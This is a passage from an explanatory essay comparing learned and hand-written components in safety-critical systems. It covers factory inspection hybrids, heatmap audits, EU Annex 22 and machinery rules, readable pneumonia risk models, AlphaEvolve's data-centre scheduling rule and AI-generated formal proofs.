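The United States was still working out its own approach in 2026. The programme for the NRC's January meeting with the nuclear industry included presentations on AI-assisted inspections of reactor heads and on developing a protocol for qualifying AI (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2026). Regulators have signalled support for uses that keep an analyst involved, according to EPRI Journal, but full autonomy would require much more evidence and changes to the rules.

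As in the C-130 inspection, an analyst who sees only what the network flags can't catch the cracks it misses, so removing the analyst would add few misses at the screening stage. The difficulty would be in judging the flagged areas. In the 2022 field trial, only about 13% of the flags came from noise with no identifiable cause in the tube. About 56% came from weld edges or mechanical marks, which can resemble flaws and need an expert's judgement. An autonomous network would have to classify the signals in the same 463 feet of suspicious data as cracks or harmless. The Ringhals network has been tested on finding places worth looking at, and a plant would need separate trials to show that it could also identify which of them contain cracks.

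## Factory vision systems that combine rules and learned classifiers

At Ringhals, a network picks out suspicious data and a person judges it. A production line that makes a part every few seconds leaves a person little time to judge each one, so factories often give one of those two jobs to a hand-written program. The resulting hybrid system combines learned and hand-engineered components for one task, and how engineers connect them determines which component's mistakes reach the customer.

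### Tasks for rules and tasks for networks

MVTec's *Classical Machine Vision vs. Deep Learning* recommends rules for measuring, positioning and barcode reading, and it recommends neural networks for variable objects, complex textures and unknown defects. MVTec sells both kinds of software, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

Rules suit measurement because an engineer can write down exactly what counts as correct. Suppose a hole must be 8 millimetres across, give or take 0.1, and the camera records 20 pixels per millimetre. The program finds the edges of the hole and rejects the part unless they are 158 to 162 pixels apart. The engineer can work out in advance that misplacing one edge by a pixel makes the measurement wrong by 0.05 millimetres.

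A barcode reader can even check what it has read. For the 13-digit code on retail goods, the program multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the products. The total must be a multiple of 10, and it never is when exactly one digit is misread. Two errors can cancel out, for example when neighbouring digits that differ by 5 swap places, but an engineer can work out every such case. Checking for a screw can be simpler still if its head is always brighter than the empty hole.

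Surface inspection has moved towards neural networks because nobody can write a rule that defines a surface defect. No two weld seams have the same ripples, so a rule against irregular edges would reject most good welds, and a rule that allowed for every harmless ripple would be extremely long. But an experienced welder can sort photographs of welds into good and bad without describing the difference, and a network can learn from the sorted photographs. David Dechow and Andrew Ng name welding, steel, semiconductors and electronics as fields where rules may not be enough in *Designing Effective Traditional and Deep Learning-Based Inspection Systems for Machine Vision Applications* (Vision Systems Design, 2021).

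Some causes of failure affect both rule-based and learned inspection systems. Dechow and Ng describe a system whose results changed when nearby workers got new uniforms in a colour that reflected more light. They also warn about engineers who switch a screw to a cheaper alloy without telling whoever looks after the camera. A factory can list both causes in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for either type of system.

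### Rules that locate the part for a network

In the simplest hybrid, a hand-written program finds the part and a neural network classifies its surface. The program matches the part's outline to a stored template to find its position and rotation, then rotates and crops the photograph. The network always receives the part in the same position and at the same angle, so it needs fewer training examples. It also can't learn accidental correlations with anything outside the crop, such as the colour of the conveyor belt.

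The hand-written cropping program fails in predictable ways. If oil hides some of the outline, the template matches poorly, and the program can send the part to a person. Suppose the program crops 0.5% of photographs wrongly and detects 90% of those errors from the poor match. The network then classifies only 0.05% of parts from a bad crop. If the network misses 3% of defects even when the crop is correct, it causes nearly all the remaining misses, and checking the template match doesn't help the factory predict them.

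### Re-examining rejects, or letting either inspector reject

In two other layouts, the rules and the network each perform a complete inspection. In re-examination, the network checks only parts that the rules have rejected, and can return them to the line. In an either-can-reject system, both inspect every part, and a rejection by either is final.

Suppose the rules miss a share *m*₁ of the defective parts and wrongly reject a share *f*₁ of the sound ones, and the network's shares are *m*₂ and *f*₂. If their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are:

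| Layout | Missed defects | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ |
| Either can reject | *m*₁*m*₂ | *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂ |

The factory in the earlier example makes 10,000 defective and 190,000 sound parts a year. Before any safeguards, its rules miss 800 defects and its network misses 300. If the rules also reject 5% of sound parts and the network 2%, the yearly totals are:

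| Layout | Missed defects | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 800 | 9,500 |
| Network alone | 300 | 3,800 |
| Re-examination | 1,076 | 190 |
| Either can reject | 24 | 13,110 |

Having the network re-examine what the rules reject removes 98% of the rules' false calls, but it can't recover any of the 800 defects that the rules passed, and the network wrongly passes 276 more. Rejecting an item when either the rules or the network flags it almost eliminates missed defects but adds 3,610 false calls.

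The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because faint scratches are hard for both the rules and the network to detect. If 240 of the network's 300 misses are among the 800 defects that the rules miss, re-examination misses 860 defects and either-can-reject misses 240. The two totals always add up to 1,100, so more overlap means fewer misses with re-examination and more with either-can-reject. Whatever the overlap, re-examination misses at least 800 defects and either-can-reject misses at most 300.

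A hybrid isn't always the best choice. If the rules and the network make mistakes independently, re-examination costs least when a missed defect is less than about 4.7 times as expensive as a false call. Letting either one reject a part costs least when a missed defect is more than about 34 times as expensive. Between those values, the network alone costs least.

That calculation leaves out the network's unlisted failures, which affect the two layouts differently. Suppose the network classifies every part as sound during the month of unfamiliar alloy, when the factory makes 833 defective parts. Under re-examination, all 833 get through. Under either-can-reject, only the defects the rules miss get through, about 67 if scratches are as clear on the alloy as before. If the network instead classifies every part as scratched, the reject bin overflows, and someone will soon investigate.

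If either the rules or the network can reject a part, the system keeps the main benefit of having a list of the ways the rules can fail, because adding the network can reduce the number of missed defects but never raise it. A factory that prefers to have the network re-examine parts the rules reject can get some of this protection by limiting what the network may overrule. For instance, it could let the network clear marks of 30 to 40 pixels, which may be hairs, but reject any part with a longer mark, whatever the network's score.

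### Re-examination of circuit boards

Electronics factories have good reason to want rejects re-examined. After soldering, a machine photographs each circuit board, takes measurements such as how far a component has shifted or turned, and compares them with limits set by a test engineer. People then recheck the rejects by hand. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) uses data in which about 99% of the rejects were false calls.

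Pfab and Rothering tested learned models that recheck the machine's rejects before people see them, using the machine's measurements rather than the photographs. The targets were to let through no more than 1% of the real defects and to spare people from reviewing at least 40% of the false calls. The researchers divided the older half of the data at random for training and testing, and two models, each made up of many decision trees, met both targets on average. The researchers then ran those two models on the newer half, in five consecutive slices.

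| | Target | Balanced random forest | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects let through | At most 1% | 5.3–9.4% | 10.2–15.0% |
| False calls removed | At least 40% | 41.5–78.0% | 39.7–76.0% |

The models still removed many false calls, but they let through at least five times as many defects as the target allowed. The problem had not shown up with the random split because the training and test data came from the same period. Pfab and Rothering found groups of similar measurements that appeared only at certain times. They reviewed four earlier studies of this task, none of which had analysed such changes.

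A model that misses the target can still be useful. On the first new slice, the balanced random forest let through 7.3% of the defects and removed 67.5% of the false calls. If 80 of every 10,000 rejects are real defects, the model misses about 6 of them and people avoid about 6,700 unnecessary checks, or more than 1,100 per missed defect. A toy maker might accept that trade, but a maker of brake controllers probably wouldn't.

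A factory would also find it hard to notice the decline, because nobody checks a board once the model clears it, and the factory stops collecting the correct answers that would reveal mistakes. Pfab and Rothering suggest rechecking a random sample, but as with the C-130 scans, a small sample would probably contain no missed defects.

### Rules that judge a network's findings

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes how a Bosch plant in India inspects fuel injector needles, using neural networks to find marks and rules to judge whether the marks matter. Cameras photograph each needle from 18 angles. One network outlines marks on the seat, the area that includes the sealing line, and another checks for a bent shaft.

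Ten written rules, taken from Bosch's existing quality standards, then determine which marks on the seat are acceptable. In most of the lower seat, for example, a mark can measure up to 28 by 28 pixels, though a grinding mark may be larger. On the sealing line, only one mark is acceptable, and it must be smaller than 18 by 18 pixels. More than five acceptable marks in one photograph also lead to rejection. The engineers photographed a target of known size to convert the limits from millimetres to pixels.

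Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the system on 276 sound and 104 defective needles. When the system rejected a needle for any detection in any photograph, it rejected 159 sound needles (57.6%). With the rules, it rejected 30 (10.9%). It caught all 104 defective needles in both cases.

The either-can-reject formula predicts the high false-call rate seen without rules when each needle has many views. If the 18 views were independent, a 4.7% chance of a false mark in each would be enough to reject 57.6% of sound needles. Having many views also helps catch real defects. The seat network found only 37% of the marks that people had labelled in single test images, but a defective needle has 18 chances to be caught.

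The rules only re-examine the network's detections, so they can increase the number of missed defects but not reduce it. They added no misses in this test, although a perfect result on 104 needles is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.8%. Some possible misses are predictable. When the network correctly located a mark, the overlap between its box and the true one averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a mark measures 30 by 30 pixels, which is over the limit, and the network draws a smaller, centred box with an overlap of 0.71. That box measures about 25 by 25 pixels, so the rules accept the mark. Engineers can measure how often this happens and lower the limit to compensate.

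### Heatmaps and failure lists

Many inspection systems come with heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photograph that seem to have influenced the network most. A heatmap that highlights a scratch can give false reassurance.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, audited heatmaps for silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. A wafer map shows which chips are faulty, and patterns such as a ring or a scratch can help engineers trace the cause. The researchers trained four kinds of network to recognise these patterns. Two were equally accurate, at about 90% averaged over the classes, and the researchers made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a popular method.

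The heatmaps for one of these networks showed nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect, and those for the other usually showed one in a lower corner. The correlation between the heat and the faulty chips was practically zero (0.04 for the first network and 0.02 for the second). An engineer who saw only a wafer with faults in the upper left might have thought the first network had found them. A third network, with a different heatmap method, reached a correlation of 0.32, although it recognised the patterns less accurately.

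Jia and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the network by blanking out the hottest pixels first and recording how quickly the network's score fell. The third network's heatmaps did better than those of the other networks, but the ranking reversed when the researchers blurred pixels instead, so a heatmap's measured quality depends partly on the test. Another heatmap method, which covers random patches of the image thousands of times and records the effect on the score, did better than the usual method for every network in the blanking test.

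Even a perfect heatmap shows only which parts of one photograph influenced the network's output, while a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) must list the conditions under which the network will fail on other photographs. If a network that checks for scratches relies on the dull metal next to a scratch, the heatmap will highlight the area around the scratch, much as it would for a network that had learned to detect the scratch itself. Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting what to investigate. If they keep highlighting the clamp that holds the parts, an engineer can change the clamp and see whether the scores change.

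Heatmaps might help flag a network's individual mistakes. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of heatmap for each part that a network had passed, and treated a suspicious pattern of overlap as a warning. The network had missed 19 of 110 defective parts. The comparison flagged 10 of those 19, while a confidence threshold flagged only 2.

The advantage is smaller than it seems, because the comparison also flagged 64 sound parts, while the confidence threshold flagged only 13. About 13% of the parts flagged by each method were defective, so a stricter threshold might have done as well as the comparison. A stronger version of the comparison flagged 17 of the 19 missed defects, but also more than half of the sound parts that the network had passed.

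### The draft rules for medicine factories

Medicine factories in the European Union must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) began consulting on *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI. It covers learned models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using a camera to reject cracked vials would probably be a critical use.

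Under the draft, a factory may use only frozen models in critical applications, and the models must always give the same output for the same input. This rules out large language models and models that keep learning. Factories may use language models for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the results.

A frozen, repeatable model can still fail in ways that nobody has listed, and most of the draft's other demands address that problem.

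| Subject | What the factory must do |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Describe common and rare variations, and divide them into subgroups such as sites, materials and types of defect |
| Required performance | Do at least as well as the process that the model replaces |
| Test data | Cover every subgroup with enough examples; keep the data away from the people who train the model |
| Explanation | Record which features contributed to each test decision, with heatmaps or similar tools where applicable, and review them before approval |
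| Confidence | Log the scores where applicable, and consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low |
| Operation | Watch for changes in performance and inputs; assess whether any change calls for a new test |

Testing each subgroup could require many examples. By the 3/*n* rule, a model must catch all of about 300 examples of one type of defect to show that it misses no more than 1% of that type. For eight types, the factory needs about 2,400 examples. Subgroup testing is still the most useful requirement in the table, because an average can obscure a weakness on one type. The comparison with the old process is sensible too, although it requires the factory to measure how many defects its human inspectors miss.

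The demand for explanations is weaker. A reviewer could approve a heatmap like those in the wafer audit because it shows one blob over one defect, and PIC/S doesn't ask anyone to test whether the heatmap shows what the classifier actually relied on. PIC/S could fix this by asking the factory to blank out the highlighted area and check that the classifier's score falls.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a failure that freezing a model would not prevent, because it didn't depend on the model changing. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it found none of the words it relied on, such as "sterile", and never rated an incident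 above medium. Staff approved each rating because it seemed plausible, and reviewers noticed the problem only when they compared several months of results. The draft annex's rules on subgroups and changes of use would have been more likely to prevent it.

The exclusions may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft. At a meeting in February 2026, industry groups asked for more flexibility, including possibly using language models in critical applications (EMA, 2026). The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to reconsider the matter. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, such as how the annex could accommodate models that adapt or give varying answers, and how reliably guardrails can contain their mistakes. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of the safeguards.

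In February the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article.

### Safety standards for machinery

A component that protects people, such as a camera that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close, is subject to different rules from a scratch checker, which protects product quality. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. In the 2010 edition of its software part, IEC 61508-3, the table of design techniques has one entry for AI, which covers using AI to correct faults. It recommends against this technique at levels 2 to 4 and gives no recommendation at level 1. The entry is a poor guide to a frozen network that recognises people, which doesn't correct faults.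 IEC (2025) has since drafted a third edition.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A factory takes the last approach when it uses a network to steer a robot but a simple light barrier to stop it. The barrier still works if the network fails in an unexpected way.

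TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can use existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for demonstrating them. For Class III, they can't do that either. A network that no longer learns doesn't automatically belong in Class I, because the classes depend on the available evidence. TR 5469 sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would.

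### Self-evolving safety components

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess six categories of product before sale. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Software can be a safety component, but only if its failure would endanger people, so an ordinary vision system that checks for scratches would not count.

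The regulation does not make clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development and then stopped. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because training makes a model complex and unpredictable whether or not it continues to learn. This reading is strained, since a frozen model no longer evolves. But it fits one of the regulation's reasons for requiring outside assessment, which is that the methods for assessing the risks of new technology are uncertain. That uncertainty applies to frozen models too.

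Changing behaviour and unpredictable failure are different problems. A hand-written program might reset its brightness threshold every morning from the strength of the lamp, but an engineer can still list what happens if the lamp sensor fails. With a frozen network, nobody may know which people it will overlook, even though the network never changes.

The meaning of "self-evolving" could also affect which networks must meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes a law of July 2026 that exempts machinery from direct application of the EU's AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component is high-risk only if product law also requires an independent assessment.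 If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, many of them could therefore be exempt from both the independent assessment and the new requirements.

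## Readable models chosen over neural networks in pneumonia care and data centres

A learned component can be a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a set of graphs fitted to data, rather than a neural network. In the 1990s, researchers working on pneumonia chose readable models even though a neural network was more accurate. Google later chose a few lines of readable code to help run its data centres, and that code performed better than the neural-network alternative.

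### The asthma rule

The pneumonia researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

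On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an AUC of 0.77. This means that out of 100 pairs of patients with different outcomes, the network would put about 86 in the right order of risk and logistic regression about 77.

The gap is much smaller in the project's other dataset. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tested eight methods on records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They used each model to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, then counted how many of those had died. Whether they selected 10% or 60% of the patients, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead in AUC on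 these patients at about 0.02. The wide gap seems to come from a smaller study of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The models in that study predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

Another model in the project learned written rules from the data. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

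The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew they could fix it by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or changing the records so that every asthmatic patient counted as a death. They set the network aside because they didn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get faster treatment, for example, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

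The researchers accepted more errors of known kinds because they feared that *H*, the harm from failures nobody has listed, was large. They had no estimate of *H* and only one example of the kind of failure it might include.

### How the additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which gives each patient a score:

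score = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *xⱼ* is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and *fⱼ* is a graph that shows how many points the fact adds or takes away. Each *fᵢⱼ* does the same for a pair of facts. The starting value β₀ represents the average patient. The model turns the score into a probability of death:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, roughly the average in this dataset. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and no other factor changes the score, the score is −0.85 and the risk is about 30%.

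The training program learns the shapes of the graphs from the data. It first fits a graph for each of the 46 facts by adding up many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of facts by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and adds graphs for the best ten, making 56 in total. Apart from those ten pairs, a fact has the same effect on the score whatever else is true of the patient, so a doctor can see everything the model does by looking at the 56 graphs.

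A network with the same 46 inputs offers no such guarantee, although its named inputs make it easier to understand than the scratch checker. Someone could switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for every patient and see whether the predicted risk fell, then repeat this for the other facts and for all 1,035 pairs. But the network may also respond to combinations of three or more facts, and there are 15,180 sets of three alone.

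The additive model learned that asthma lowers risk, just as the older models had. Caruana and colleagues could see this in the asthma graph and proposed deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma adds points. Deleting it would still understate asthmatic patients' risk, because the model would treat asthma as making no difference. Redrawing it requires a number that can't be calculated from the records, because most of these patients had received intensive care, so doctors would have to estimate it. Retraining the model without asthma might not work either, because Caruana and colleagues warn that removing one fact this way changes the graphs for related facts, so wheezing might take over some of asthma's effect.

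The other graphs suggest that the researchers in the 1990s were right to worry. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients sought help sooner and got more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease and suggests that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns too. Reading the rule-based model had revealed one failure mode, but nobody noticed these two at the time because the model had no rules about them.

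The heart-rate graph showed a different problem, a gap in the data between 40 and 120. The database recorded normal and missing heart rates as zero, so about 91% of patients had a value of zero. If a hospital entered a normal heart rate of 80 as 80 instead of zero, the model would have no data to base its answer on. An FMEA team could list this failure on a worksheet, along with a simple safeguard that converts normal heart rates to zero.

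Caruana and colleagues also tested the additive model on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single facts only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

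The additive model with pairs was the most accurate of the five on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on the other task. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so it would have scored around 0.86, about the same as the additive model. This comparison covers only the dataset where the network's lead was small, so an additive model might not have closed the 0.09 gap on the other dataset.

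The model for returning patients is also much harder to check. It uses 3,956 facts and has 4,456 graphs, so a doctor who spent five minutes on each graph would need about 370 hours to look at them all. A doctor can still read the few graphs that matter most for one patient to help explain that patient's prediction. But as with a heatmap, explaining predictions one at a time doesn't produce a list of failure modes.

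### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of readability. When the data consists of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. While helping to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data, and trying again.

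Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
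- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases, the model predicts no arrest. A computer found these rules by minimising a total:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The value of λ is the accuracy that the engineer will give up to make the list one rule shorter, a trade-off that few methods make as explicit. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

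Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is an odd example of a black box, since experts designed it and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predict arrests about as well as readable ones, which matters because a readable model could match COMPAS just because COMPAS is poor. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

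Neither proposal settles what to do when the black box is clearly better. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes task that needs one, but she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that readable models can take a lot of work to build. Most inspection tasks in factories and power stations involve images or ultrasonic signals, and for these the trade-off between accuracy and readability that she calls a myth is often real.

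### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, tested accuracy should usually count for more than explanation, because doctors often don't know why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done serious harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, and only clinical trials proved them wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and miss more disease.

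London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia case. The records show who died under the care that hospitals actually gave, and the prediction about asthma was correct about those deaths. The mistake was using it to decide who needed care, which the data could not support. The larger dataset fits this argument well, because it covered only hospital patients and nobody treated at home. Every model trained on it, readable or not, therefore predicted something somewhat different from what doctors wanted to know. London would approve a model only for specific tasks on which people have tested it, ideally in trials that compare it with ordinary care.

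Caruana accepts part of this. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The remaining disagreement is about how anyone would notice the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go straight to intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look accurate on any number of new records from the same hospitals, so ordinary accuracy tests will favour it over a model that predicts 20%. If doctors use it to send 1,000 asthmatic patients home, they will expect 50 deaths, but 200 patients will die. A clinical trial could reveal the error, but some patients in it might die first, whereas a doctor could spot the error in the asthma graph in a few seconds.

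London's best reply is that the suspicions people form by reading a model can be wrong. Caruana and colleagues only suspected that better care explained why chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they wanted to investigate before changing the graph. A doctor who redraws graphs to match current medical theory could remove a real pattern if the theory is wrong, as it was when surgeons removed too much tissue. Readable models may also lead people to treat correlations as causes, which Caruana and colleagues warn against too.

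In a 2005 study, Cooper, Caruana and their colleagues concluded that even small improvements in prediction are valuable for a disease as common as pneumonia, citing an estimate of 4.1 million American cases a year. If doctors sent 30% of those patients home on a model's advice, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the death rate would amount to about 1,230 deaths a year.

Some ethicists have replied to London that patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction. If doctors can tell when to overrule a readable model, they may get better results with it than with a more accurate one they can't question. This is plausible but needs testing in the kind of trial London recommends.

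The case for a readable model is strong for data like the pneumonia records, because the model loses little accuracy and lets doctors catch errors that would count as correct in ordinary tests. But doctors should still run the trial, since they can't tell from the graphs whether their repairs worked. London's argument is stronger for tasks such as reading scans, where a network may be far more accurate.

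### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

In a more recent example, from Google's data centres, choosing the readable option did not reduce performance. A program called Borg decides which machine should run each computing job. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, that memory is wasted because no new job can use it. Google wanted a better way to rank the machines that could take each job.

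It used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly changes a program, tests each version, and builds on the best ones. A simulator based on past data-centre workloads supplied the test results. AlphaEvolve produced this rule:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals. The following example applies the rule to an invented job that needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

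| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 5 cores, 160 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores badly because the job would leave it with one core and 144 GB of memory that few other jobs could use. The two fractions penalise this imbalance, since their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. Among balanced machines, the one with the most free space scores best.

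Engineers can also see from the formula how it might fail. If a job asked for no memory, *m* would be zero and the program would try to divide by zero. The rule ignores disk space, so it could leave disks half empty without counting the unused space as waste. Neither failure would be hard to prevent or monitor.

The new rule did better than the existing one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not been given, so Google introduced it across all its data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

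Google chose the rule over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. It said that the rule performed better and that the code was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Because the rule was better in all these respects, the case supports Rudin's view that readable models can compete, but it doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for predictability.

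The stakes were also fairly low, because Borg uses the rule only to rank machines it has already found able to run the job. A bad score, whether from the rule or from a neural network in its place, would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

The rule has features of both hand-engineered and learned components. No person specified its steps, and AlphaEvolve selected it for its results on past data, much as training selects the numbers in a network. But an engineer can read it in a minute and work out what it will do with any job. Its failures are predictable because it is short and uses quantities engineers understand, whether or not a person wrote it.

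### Code that AI writes and proves

Hand-engineered components have often lost to learned ones because good code takes people a long time to write, and even longer to prove correct. A formal proof can show that a program has a property for every possible input, which testing cannot do. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of the property. A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

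Until recently, formal verification took too much labour for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

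Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the program didn't crash on the inputs it received. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned these tests into specifications that cover every input below a certain size, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 megabytes. Within that limit, the proofs show that the tested programs will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system, so they don't rule out faults in a real chip.

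OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but people need to trust only the checker and the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI system can make any number of mistakes while writing a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the system then tries again.

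OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and wrote fixes for them. These libraries were ordinary explicit code that people had already tested heavily. Proofs that take little work to produce could remove whole categories of unlisted failure from such code and so reduce its *H*.

The savings apply only to tasks that someone can specify. An engineer could ask an AI system to prove that the hand-written scratch checker never crashes, and that it always requests a second photograph when the metal's brightness is 215 or more. But the engineer couldn't ask for a proof that it finds every scratch, because nobody has defined a scratch in terms of pixels. Barcode readers, measuring programs and schedulers stand to gain much more than programs that look for cracks or surface defects.

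Failures could even become harder to predict when code takes little effort to write. If an AI system can write 100,000 lines of inspection rules in an afternoon, a factory's engineers may be tempted to keep adding rules until the program is as accurate as a neural network. Nobody could then list all the ways the rules might interact, and a proof would cover only the properties that someone had thought to specify.

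The same limit would have applied to the pneumonia models. Doctors could specify that, all else being equal, asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk. They could check this in the additive model by looking at the asthma graph and any pairs that include asthma, and an AI system might be able to prove it for a small network. But the doctors would first have to suspect that asthma was a problem, and in the 1990s they learned that from a readable model.

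## Aircraft collision avoidance: written rules, computed tables and neural networks

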